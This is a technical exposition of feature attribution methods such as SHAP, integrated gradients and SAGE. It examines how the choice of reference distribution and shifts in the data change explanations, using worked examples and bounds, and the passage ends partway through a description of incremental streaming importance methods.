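# Baselines for Feature Attribution When the Data Change: Moving and Learned Reference Distributions

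## Baselines, reference distributions and shifts in the data

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes a row of inputs, or features (for example, a loan applicant's income, debts and credit history), and returns a number, such as the probability that the applicant will default. An attribution method gives each feature a positive or negative share of that number. Two of the best-known methods are SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

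Both methods divide up the difference between the prediction and the model's output at some point of comparison. People often choose a sample of the training data for this comparison once and then keep using it. But the population changes as applicants get younger, prices rise, or a lender expands into a new region. After a few years the sample may describe people who no longer apply, which raises the question of whether to replace it and how that would affect the explanations.

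### Why there has to be a comparison

Suppose grading software gives a student's essay a B+, and the student asks why. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use a case like this to argue that the essay should be compared with those that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays. A B+ may well be above average among all the essays, in which case the essay's features would receive positive attributions on balance. Compared with the A− essays, they would receive negative attributions on balance, even though the essay and the software are the same.

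People also explain events by contrast. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on a review by Miller, who found that people answer the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the event that happened and Q is one that did not.

Feature attribution also needs a baseline or reference distribution because most models can't run on a row with a missing value. To see how the output changes when a feature is removed, we have to put another value in its place. A baseline is a single complete input that represents "no information" and supplies the replacement values. For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black image. Other researchers train the baseline or look for one where the model's output is neutral. A reference distribution supplies the replacement values by random draw, and a background sample is the finite set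 of rows used to represent that distribution in a computation.

### The Shapley value

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the features. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, $S$ for any subset of them, and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. This $v$ is the value function. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

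$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average change in output from adding $i$, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

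*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) includes a small example with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1+x_2)^3$, the input $(5,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$. The model outputs 0 with neither feature present, 125 with only $x_1$, 1 with only $x_2$, and 216 with both. If $x_1$ goes in first, it adds 125 and $x_2$ adds 91. If $x_2$ goes in first, it adds 1 and $x_1$ adds 215. Averaging the two orders gives $x_1$ a value of 170 and $x_2$ a value of 46, which sum to 216.

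A set of $n$ features has $2^n$ subsets, so an exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Software therefore samples orderings or uses the structure of particular models, such as decision trees.

Much of the method's appeal comes from a theorem showing that the Shapley value is the only rule that always shares out the full payoff, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never changes the payoff, and adds each player's shares when games are added. But the theorem assumes that $v$ is given, and a machine-learning model doesn't come with one. Someone has to decide what the model outputs "when only the features in $S$ are present", and different decisions produce different Shapley values for the same prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi write that this makes the uniqueness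 result "meaningless".

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients works for models with usable slopes, such as neural networks. The obvious thing to try with such a model is the slope at the input itself, and it fails in easy cases. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat: at an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for the rise. Their remedy is to collect slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

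$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average slope with respect to feature $i$ along the path from baseline to input, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes along that path. In practice, 20 to 300 slope evaluations approximate the integral well enough.

For the cubed sum above, the slope at the point $(5\alpha,\alpha)$ is $3(6\alpha)^2$ for both features, which averages 36. Feature $x_1$ changes by 5 units and $x_2$ by 1, so integrated gradients attributes 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$. The total is again 216, but the split differs from the Shapley values of 170 and 46, even though both calculations are correct. The gap can be larger. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with input $(1,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first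 feature and the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between those answers "somewhat subjective".

The original uniqueness argument for integrated gradients does not hold as first stated. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites published counterexamples and gives four sets of conditions, each of which singles out the method within a class of attribution methods. None of the four specifies which baseline to use.

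### From one baseline to many

The Shapley calculation above used a single baseline, $x'$. Its value function, $v(S)=f(x_S;x'_{N\setminus S})$, evaluates the model with the features in $S$ set to their input values and the rest set to their baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi call this baseline Shapley.

A single baseline has an awkward blind spot. If a feature has the same value in the input as in the baseline, swapping it changes nothing and it gets zero. With an all-black baseline, then, no black pixel can ever matter, even in a picture of a black cat. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With a zero baseline the dark regions got low attributions, and with 1,000 random images as baselines the dark parts of the objects showed up. (They show a handful of images, so this illustrates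 the problem more than it measures it.)

Random-baseline Shapley extends baseline Shapley by drawing baselines from a distribution $D$, computing the Shapley values for each, and averaging them. Shapley values are linear in the value function, so averaging the attributions gives the same result as averaging the value function first. Merrick and Taly prove a version of this, as do Chen, Lundberg and Lee. With a background sample of 500 rows, for example, SHAP in this form is exactly the average of 500 baseline Shapley calculations, one per row, as *QuadraSHAP* (2026) shows for the general case. Replacing the background sample therefore replaces the comparisons being averaged.

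Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, did the same for integrated gradients and named the result expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Each draw picks a baseline and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input. A draw needs only one gradient evaluation, so using many baselines is practical.

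All of these methods share an adding-up property, which goes by the names efficiency, completeness and local accuracy:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i.$$

The term $\phi_0$ is the base value. With one baseline it is $f(x')$; with a reference distribution it is the model's average output over that distribution. Since $f(x)$ doesn't depend on the reference, any change of reference that moves the base value must move at least one attribution too. A linear model $f(x)=\sum_i\beta_i x_i+b$ makes the bookkeeping easy to see. Under random-baseline Shapley, feature $i$ gets $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean in the reference, and the base value is the prediction at the means. (The corresponding corollary in Lundberg and Lee prints the base value as $b$ alone, which is right only when $\sum_i\beta_i\mu_i$ is zero.)

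An average attribution can also hide large positive and negative values that cancel. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bike rentals for a certain hour. The hour of day had an average attribution of only 3, yet it had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. The average also depends on which rows are sampled. With 100 background rows, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's attribution ran from −36 to 15, compared with 0.0 to 5.1 for the full test set. Two samples of 100 rows from the same population can therefore give an attribution opposite signs. Anyone who refreshes a background sample and sees the attributions change has to rule out sampling error before concluding that the data have shifted.

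### Local and global attribution

The attributions described so far are local, meaning each concerns one prediction. Global attribution ranks features across a whole dataset. A common method averages the absolute values of the local attributions over many rows. SAGE instead uses the Shapley value to divide the model's predictive performance, rather than a single output, among the features.

When the data change, a global ranking built by averaging local attributions can shift even if the model and the reference stay fixed, because the average covers different rows. Unlike local attributions, a SAGE ranking also depends on the true outcomes, because it scores the predictions against them.

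### Two value functions

Drawing the absent features from the reference distribution, without regard to the features that are present, gives the interventional value function (also called marginal). The alternative is the conditional, or observational, value function, which fills them in from their distribution *given* the features that are present:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

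The interventional and conditional functions agree when the features are independent, but can differ in very simple cases when they are not. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. For the input $(1,1)$ the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so the attributions must sum to ½. The interventional function gives all of it to the first feature. The conditional function gives ¼ to each, because knowing that the second feature is 1 reveals that the first is also 1.

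Researchers have long disagreed about whether that second ¼ is an error. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function, then computed the interventional one as an approximation that assumes independence. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional function is the right choice, because an explanation of a model should credit only the inputs that cause its output. Critics answer that this function runs the model on rows that never occur, such as $(1,0)$ in the example, where the model's output may mean very little. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For a rejected borrower who wants to know what to change, they prefer the interventional function. In their test on loan data, resetting features to their means in the order of interventional attributions cut the predicted risk far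 more than using the conditional order. The model was linear in its log-odds, so that result follows almost directly from the formula $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. For a biologist looking for genes that drive a drug response, they prefer the conditional function. In a test with 40 causal genes planted among 1,000, it recovered more of them than the interventional function did from a sparse model that had kept only some of each correlated group. Usage hasn't settled either. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional version as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional one as standard. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, treats them as two different quantities, neither uniformly better,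 and notes that recent releases of the popular tree software default to the interventional one.

With a moving reference, the interventional and conditional functions differ in practice as well as in philosophy. The interventional function needs only rows to draw from, while the conditional function needs an estimate of how the features depend on each other for every subset. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the naive estimate can fail badly. If none of the input's values occurs elsewhere in the data, conditioning on any feature leaves only the input itself, and every feature gets the same attribution. The input's values are more likely to be missing from a short window of recent rows.

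### Shifts in the data, changes in the model

$P(X)$ denotes the distribution of the inputs, and $P(Y\mid X)$ denotes the distribution of the target the model predicts, given the inputs. Concept drift is any change over time in the joint distribution $P(X, Y)$. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, distinguish two basic kinds. In covariate shift, which they call virtual drift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. For example, younger people start applying for loans, but applicants with a given profile default as often as before. In real drift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, as when a recession makes applicants with the same profile default more often. Both kinds can easily happen together.

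A local attribution depends on the model $f$, the input $x$ and the reference, but not on the target $Y$. We can therefore say fairly exactly what a new reference can and can't do.

If the inputs shift while the model stays frozen, a fixed reference gives any particular applicant exactly the same attributions as on the first day. They still correctly describe how the applicant's prediction differs from the old population's average, though that comparison may no longer be of interest. A new reference replaces it with a comparison to the current population, but doesn't make the model more accurate on unfamiliar inputs. If the drift is real, meaning that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, a new reference doesn't correct the frozen model's predictions, and the attributions were already faithful to the model.

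If someone retrains the model while the inputs are stable, perhaps because of real drift, the old attributions describe a model that is no longer in use, so they need to be recomputed with the new one. The old background sample can still be used, but its base value also needs recomputing because the new model's average output over the same rows may differ. Haug and colleagues derive a useful check from the adding-up property: if the prediction for a row has changed, then the base value or at least one attribution must have changed.

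In streaming applications, where models keep learning as data arrive, the inputs and the model usually change together. Haug and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier on artificial data, in batches of 250 observations. Its average SHAP attributions change sharply from one time step to the next, after covariate shift as well as after real drift. The example is good evidence that old attributions become outdated in a stream, but because the classifier learned from each new batch and each average covered new rows, it can't show how much of the change a new reference would account for.

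Separating the two effects takes one extra calculation. Write $\phi(f,D)$ for the attributions of one fixed input under model $f$ and reference $D$, with subscripts 1 and 2 for before and after:

$$\phi(f_2,D_2)-\phi(f_1,D_1)=\bigl[\phi(f_2,D_1)-\phi(f_1,D_1)\bigr]+\bigl[\phi(f_2,D_2)-\phi(f_2,D_1)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the effect of retraining the model while keeping the old reference, and the second is the effect of then switching to the new reference. Changing the reference first can give a different split. The middle term, $\phi(f_2,D_1)$, requires both the new model and the old background sample, so a team that overwrites its sample at every retraining cannot compute it.

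## How an attribution changes when only the reference changes

Suppose a lender explains one applicant's score twice, using the same model and applicant data but first the original background sample and then a recent one. Any difference between the two explanations comes from the reference. For a linear model, computing that difference takes one multiplication per feature. For other models, the difference depends on the whole reference distribution, but its size is still bounded under the interventional value function.

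### A linear score

Let the score be 0.02 × income − 0.01 × debt, with both amounts in thousands. An applicant who earns 50 and owes 20 scores 0.80. Each feature's attribution is its coefficient times the applicant's value minus the reference mean, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$.

| | Old sample | Recent sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean income and debt | 40 and 20 | 55 and 25 |
| Base value | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Attribution to income | +0.20 | −0.10 |
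| Attribution to debt | 0 | +0.05 |
| Prediction minus base value | +0.20 | −0.05 |

The attribution to income changes sign because the average income has risen above the applicant's income of 50. The model and the applicant's income and score are unchanged.

When the means move from $\mu$ to $\mu'$, the attribution to feature $i$ changes by $-\beta_i(\mu'_i-\mu_i)$. This change doesn't depend on the applicant's own values, so every applicant's income attribution falls by 0.30 and every debt attribution rises by 0.05. A team that only compares applicants with one another can therefore keep the old sample without affecting its comparisons. But within a single explanation, the shift can change the signs of the attributions and the order of the features, which are the parts an applicant would read.

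If incomes have a standard deviation of 20, the mean of 100 random rows has a standard error of 2, which gives the income attribution a standard error of 0.04. A fall of 0.30 is far too large to be due to sampling error.

### The attribution as an average over baselines

For a nonlinear model, an interventional attribution is still an average of baseline Shapley values, and the proof is short. Write $\phi_i(x;r)$ for the value of feature $i$ when a single reference row $r$ is the baseline, and $w_S$ for the weight on subset $S$ in the Shapley formula. For a reference distribution $D$, that formula gives

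$$\phi_i(x;D)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\bigl[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}},r)-f(x_S,r)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(x;r)\bigr].$$

Inside the brackets, any features that don't come from $x$ come from $r$. The second step is valid because the sum is finite, the weights don't depend on $r$, and every subset uses the same distribution of $r$. Merrick and Taly give this proof.

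Once the model and the applicant are fixed, then, each possible reference row has a fixed attribution attached to it, and the reference distribution only determines how much weight each row gets. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the reference comes from a new distribution $D'$, the result is a weighted average:

$$\phi_i\bigl(x;(1-\lambda)D+\lambda D'\bigr)=(1-\lambda)\,\phi_i(x;D)+\lambda\,\phi_i(x;D').$$

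The attribution is linear in the reference in this sense, no matter how nonlinear the model is. Expected gradients have the same property because they also average over baselines. Replacing 50 rows in a background sample of 500 changes an attribution by one tenth of the difference between the average attribution against the new rows and the average against the discarded rows. A team that has stored an applicant's attribution against each row only has to compute the 50 new ones.

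The bike-rental example from Merrick and Taly shows how much the mix of reference rows can affect an attribution. They sorted the rows into five clusters by the attributions each row produced for a prediction of 210 rentals. In one cluster, with 27.6% of the rows and an average prediction of 28 rentals, the hour of day had an average attribution of 140. In a second, with 10.5% of the rows and an average prediction of 375, its average attribution was −247. Across all five clusters, these values largely cancel, leaving the hour with an overall attribution of 3. If 5% of all reference rows moved from the second cluster to the first, that attribution would rise by 0.05 × (140 + 247), or about 19.

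### How far an attribution can move

The total variation distance between two distributions, $d_{TV}$, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the bike example it is 0.05.

Let $R$ be the model's output range, its largest possible output minus its smallest. Adding feature $i$ to a row can change the output by at most $R$ in either direction, so $\phi_i(x;r)$, being a weighted average of such changes, lies between $-R$ and $R$ for every baseline $r$. The worst that a new reference can do is to move a share $d_{TV}$ of the probability from rows at one end of that interval to rows at the other, a distance of $2R$. Hence

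$$\bigl|\phi_i(x;D')-\phi_i(x;D)\bigr|\le 2R\,d_{TV}(D,D').$$

For a model that outputs a probability, $R$ is at most 1, so a reference shift of 0.1 can't change any attribution by more than 0.2. The bike model's predictions ran from about 0 to 600, so the limit for a shift of 0.05 is roughly 60 rentals, about three times the change of 19.

The bound also follows from two published results. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, prove that a partial dependence plot moves by at most $2B\,d_{TV}$, where $B$ is the model's largest absolute output. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction with some features held fixed and the rest drawn from the data, which is exactly the interventional value function. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write attributions as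 a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of values $v(S)$. For the Shapley value, the absolute entries in each row of that matrix sum to 2, so an attribution moves by at most twice the largest change in any $v(S)$. Together these give the bound above with $2B$ in place of $R$. (The main theorems in Lin and colleagues concern changes to the input or the model, with the reference distribution held fixed.)

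This is a worst-case limit, and there is no matching lower limit. A feature that the model ignores gets an attribution of zero under every reference. For the linear score, completely changing the shape of the reference while keeping the same means leaves every attribution unchanged.

The bound also rules nothing out for two finite samples with no rows in common, because their total variation distance is 1 even if both come from the same population. It's useful for comparing populations, or for a sample in which somebody has replaced a known fraction of the rows. For two separate samples, *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses a kernel discrepancy, which smooths each row into a small bump so that similar rows count as close. The paper bounds the change in $v(S)$ by this discrepancy times a constant. It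 takes the constant from the model's largest output alone, but the constant must also depend on the size of the region that the data occupy, because two densities spread thinly over a wide region can have a tiny discrepancy and still not overlap. The paper also uses the discrepancy to choose background rows, and often matches the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many rows. That would help anyone who refreshes a sample regularly, since less of each change in the attribution would be noise.

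### Why the bound fails for conditional attributions

The conditional value function depends on the applicant's own values. When those values are rare, it uses only a small part of the data, so a shift that barely changes the population as a whole can change the function's value drastically.

Suppose a model returns 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, and the applicant is a self-employed homeowner. In the reference population, 1% of people are self-employed, and half of the others own homes. If the share of homeowners among the self-employed falls from 90% to 10%, the total variation distance between the old and new references is only 0.008, so no interventional attribution can change by more than 0.016. Self-employment has an interventional attribution of zero under both references because the model ignores it.

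The conditional attribution changes by about 25 times the interventional bound. In the old reference, the average prediction is 0.504, and knowing that the applicant is self-employed raises it to 0.9. Once home ownership is known, self-employment adds nothing, so its attribution is ½ × [(0.9 − 0.504) + 0] = +0.198. In the new reference, the average prediction is 0.496 and knowing that the applicant is self-employed lowers it to 0.1, so the attribution is ½ × [(0.1 − 0.496) + 0] = −0.198.

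The proof fails at the step that moves the expectation outside the sum. That step needs one distribution of reference rows for all subsets, but the conditional function uses a different one for each. An argument in Merrick and Taly's paper shows that conditional attributions cannot, in general, be written as averages of single-baseline Shapley values under any reference distribution. Every single-baseline Shapley value is zero for a feature that the model ignores, so any average of them is also zero, whereas conditional attributions can give such a feature a nonzero value.

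Baniecki and colleagues also give a version of their partial dependence bound for the conditional case, but it uses the distance between the two conditional distributions at the applicant's own values. In the example that distance is 0.8, a hundred times the distance between the populations. Lin and colleagues find the same kind of term when the applicant changes and the reference doesn't. Two similar applicants can have quite different conditional attributions because their values select different slices of the data.

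Averaging over the population restores some stability. Gnasso studies a conditional Shapley importance based on squared prediction error, and bounds how far it moves when an approximation replaces the true dependence between the features. The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, computed over the whole population, so rare profiles count for little. The result assumes that each feature's own distribution stays the same, so it covers changes in how features depend on each other but not changes such as a rise in average income. It also doesn't bound the change in an individual explanation, such as the one for the self-employed homeowner.

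### Changes that the mean doesn't show

The linear score depends on the reference only through its means, which suggests the shortcut of keeping a single baseline at the current mean and updating it as data arrive. Chen and colleagues report that the original version of DeepSHAP, a fast method for neural networks, used the average input as its only reference.

The shortcut fails for the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. Explain the input $(1,1)$ with a reference in which both features have mean zero and covariance $c$. The model's average output is $\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2]=c$. With one feature fixed at 1 and the other drawn from the reference, the average is 0, and with both features present the output is 1. So

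$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-c)+(1-0)\bigr]=\frac{1-c}{2}.$$

If the covariance rises from 0 to 0.6, each attribution falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A baseline at the mean, $(0,0)$, gives each feature 0.5 both before and after the change. Monitoring the features one at a time wouldn't reveal the change either, because each feature's own distribution can stay the same.

Correlation between features can determine the sign of an attribution. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, consider the model $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$ with standardized features. The interventional attribution to the first feature is $x_1+x_1x_2-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. For the input $(1,-0.7)$, the attribution is +0.3 when $\rho=0$, 0 when $\rho=0.3$ and −0.3 when $\rho=0.6$. Hiabu and colleagues call the zero misleading because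 +0.4 from the feature alone cancels −0.4 from its share of the interaction. They recommend reporting the two terms separately. This shows the cancellation, but both terms still depend on the correlation, so one must still choose a reference.

Attributions can also change when the reference distribution's variance changes but its mean does not. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) uses the model $(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, where the features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's output at the mean input is 1, but its average output is 2, so attributions from a mean baseline sum to the output minus 1 when they should sum to the output minus 2. Because the features don't interact, the attribution to $x_1$ under the full distribution is $(x_1-1)^2$ minus its average over that distribution. If the variance of $x_1$ doubled while its mean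 stayed at 0, this attribution would fall by 1 for every input, but the one from the mean baseline would not change.

Monitoring only the base value can also miss changes in the attributions. Baniecki and colleagues use a model that returns 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and 0 otherwise, and show that the partial dependence on $x_1$ is determined entirely by the distribution of $x_2$. Their example extends to Shapley values. Assume the features are independent, $x_1$ is positive half the time, and the input is $(1,1)$. If the share of reference rows with positive $x_2$ rises from 50% to 90%, the attribution to $x_1$ rises from 0.25 to 0.45 and the attribution to $x_2$ falls from 0.25 to 0.05, while the base value stays at 0.5.

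Refreshing a reference therefore means replacing whole rows. Drawing each feature separately from its own recent values would keep the means and variances up to date but lose the dependence between features. On real data, drawing every feature separately instead of using intact rows lowered the average prediction of Merrick and Taly's bike model from 151 rentals to 141.

### The question determines the reference

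Income attributions of +0.20 and −0.10 for the same applicant are consistent when they are measured against different references. Here, the applicant's income raises the score by 0.20 relative to the average of the old sample and lowers it by 0.10 relative to the average of the recent sample.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* treats the attributions as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" That question is incomplete without a population for the expectation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the same point in statistical language: the background distribution is part of the estimand, the quantity that the calculation is supposed to estimate. Some software shrinks a background sample to a few cluster centers to save time, so its attributions estimate a different quantity from those computed with randomly sampled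 rows. A team that switches from one method to the other while refreshing the background data changes the estimand twice, once through the new data and once through the new method.

The reference can matter this much even when no time passes. Merrick and Taly explained a rejected loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When the reference was all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When it was accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first explanation might conclude that income had nothing to do with the rejection. Chen and colleagues explained the predicted mortality of a 67-year-old man. His age and sex drove the high prediction when he was compared with the general population, but neither mattered much when he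 was compared with men over 60.

Hentschel concludes that the analyst should settle the question first and derive the background from it. To explain why a prediction differs from the average, he proposes a background of real rows whose predictions are close to that average. The same reasoning applies to old and new references. If the lender promises a comparison with this year's applicants but uses the old sample, the income attribution is wrong by 0.30. Using the recent sample produces an error of the same size in the opposite direction if an auditor asks how the applicant compared with the population on which the lender validated the model. Once the question is fixed, the total variation bound limits the error from using the wrong reference.

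The right reference sample depends on the question, so a recent one isn't automatically better. A rejected applicant who asks why others got loans needs a comparison with accepted applicants, which a sample of everyone who applied doesn't provide, however recent it is. A manager who asks why the average score has risen needs an attribution of the shift itself, which is a different calculation. Even when the right population is clear, its distribution is usually unknown. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) points out that in practice people either assume the distribution or estimate it from data, so the "current population" is itself an estimate.

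The argument that neither answer is wrong is weak because it relies on the reader knowing what the comparison is, and explanations often reach people as a bare list of features and numbers. An applicant who sees "income: +0.20" will probably take it to mean that the income is good by today's standards, so an old attribution can be correct and still mislead anyone who doesn't know its reference.

### Do attributions become obsolete?

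Haug and colleagues write that local attributions can become "obsolete" whenever the model is updated or the data drift. They are right about model updates.

Their argument doesn't establish this for drift alone. The formal part is their check based on the adding-up property, which also underlies their drift test. The check starts from a row whose prediction has changed, but a frozen model always gives the same prediction for a given row. They connect the check to drift by assuming that the model keeps learning and tracks the relation between inputs and target, so that a change in the data appears as a change in the model. In their real-data example, they continuously trained a logistic regression on 315 people's answers to an IQ test, in four blocks of tasks. The median attributions changed a great deal over time, but the model was also changing throughout.

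Haug and colleagues also say, more briefly, that the base value may need updating because our understanding of what counts as missing information can change. This reason does apply to a frozen model, but calling the old attributions "obsolete" is too strong. They may only need a label such as "compared with applicants in 2023".

*VARSHAP* (2025) argues instead that an attribution at a fixed point shouldn't respond to distant data at all. The paper compares two datasets that differ in how the target depends on the inputs for one group, and explains the point $(0,0)$, which lies far from that group. SHAP gave both features positive attributions with the first dataset. With the second, one attribution grew and the other turned negative. The attributions were more consistent from VARSHAP, the paper's variance-based alternative, and from LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box around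 the input. The paper calls SHAP's behavior an inherent flaw.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because changing the relation between inputs and target changed the models as well as the data. The general observation is still correct, because an interventional attribution averages over all the reference rows, including those far from the input. Whether that's a flaw depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how the model responds to small changes around an applicant has good reason to prefer a method that ignores distant rows, but someone who wants to know why the applicant scored below the average needs those rows included, because they are part of that average.

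### Surrogates with hidden errors

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves a theorem about how a shift in the data affects a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original as its explanation. Suppose the average losses of the surrogate and the original differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$ on the training data, but in some region $A$ the surrogate's loss is higher by at least $\delta$ on average. If the data shift so that a share $\lambda$ of the new distribution comes from $A$ and the rest from the training distribution, the surrogate's loss exceeds the original's by at least $\lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0$. With $\delta=0.5$, $\varepsilon_0=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.04, although the total variation distance between the old and new data is at most 0.1. The theorem is about the surrogate's loss, so it does not prove that attributions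 go out of date.

The proof is sound, but the surrogate was just as wrong in region $A$ before the shift. The error didn't show in the average until the reweighting because there were too few cases in that region. By contrast, the loan applicant's attributions add up exactly to the prediction minus the base value under both references, and the change in them isn't evidence that the old ones were wrong.

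Li concludes more broadly that no single simplifying explanation stays valid under every distribution. This holds only if there is a region where the explanation is wrong by more than $\varepsilon_0$, and there may not be one. For the linear score, the rule "base value plus coefficient times distance from the mean" reproduces the model exactly for every applicant, whichever reference supplies the means, so no reweighting can make it fail. If the model is nonlinear and an analyst turns one applicant's attributions into a rule for scoring other people, that rule is a surrogate, and Li's theorem can apply to it. Refitting the rule to recent data may correct real errors in how it scores current applicants, and the analyst can check this against the model's outputs.

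## Experiments with planted drift: references that favour recent data

A lender who wants every explanation to use current applicants needs software that keeps the reference recent as rows arrive. Researchers test such software on data streams with a change planted at a known row, so they know when the explanations should start to change. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2022) adapted a simple importance measure to streams, and *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) did the same for SAGE, which uses the Shapley value.

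Both methods give global importance scores for a model that learns from every new row. The scores depend on the model, the labeled rows used to test it, and the reference that supplies replacement values. Most of the experiments change at least two of these at once, so they often can't isolate the effect of a recent reference.

### What the scores measure

SAGE divides up the improvement in a model's loss, which is a measure of prediction error such as squared error. Write $\ell$ for the loss, $\bar y$ for the model's average prediction and $f_S(X)$ for its average output when only the features in $S$ are present. The value function is

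$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\bar y,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X),Y)\bigr],$$

and a feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value under this $v$. If always predicting the average gives a loss of 0.60 and the full model has a loss of 0.20, the SAGE values sum to 0.40.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SAGE in 2020, defined $f_S$ with the conditional distribution but computed it with the interventional one, as Lundberg and Lee had done for SHAP. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats the two versions as separate measures, conditional SAGE and marginal SAGE, the second of which takes less computation. A low value under either doesn't by itself justify dropping a feature, since Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples in which Shapley scores select the wrong features.

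Permutation feature importance (PFI) measures only how much the loss rises when values from other rows replace the values of one feature. It removes each feature from an otherwise complete row, so it needs far fewer model runs than SAGE, but its scores don't add up to a fixed total.

### One step of each method

When a new row arrives, iPFI does the following for each feature:

1. The current model predicts the outcome, and the algorithm records the loss.
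2. The algorithm draws one earlier row from storage, copies that row's value of the feature into the new row, and runs the model again.
3. The increase in loss is the new row's contribution, $\lambda_t$.
4. The running score becomes $\hat\phi_t=(1-\alpha)\hat\phi_{t-1}+\alpha\lambda_t$, where $\alpha$ is a smoothing rate between 0 and 1.
5. The storage takes in the new row, and the model learns from it.

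The fourth step is exponential smoothing, in which each contribution loses a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight every time another row arrives. The usual conversion, $\alpha=2/(w+1)$, gives the contributions the same average age as in a sliding window of $w$ rows.

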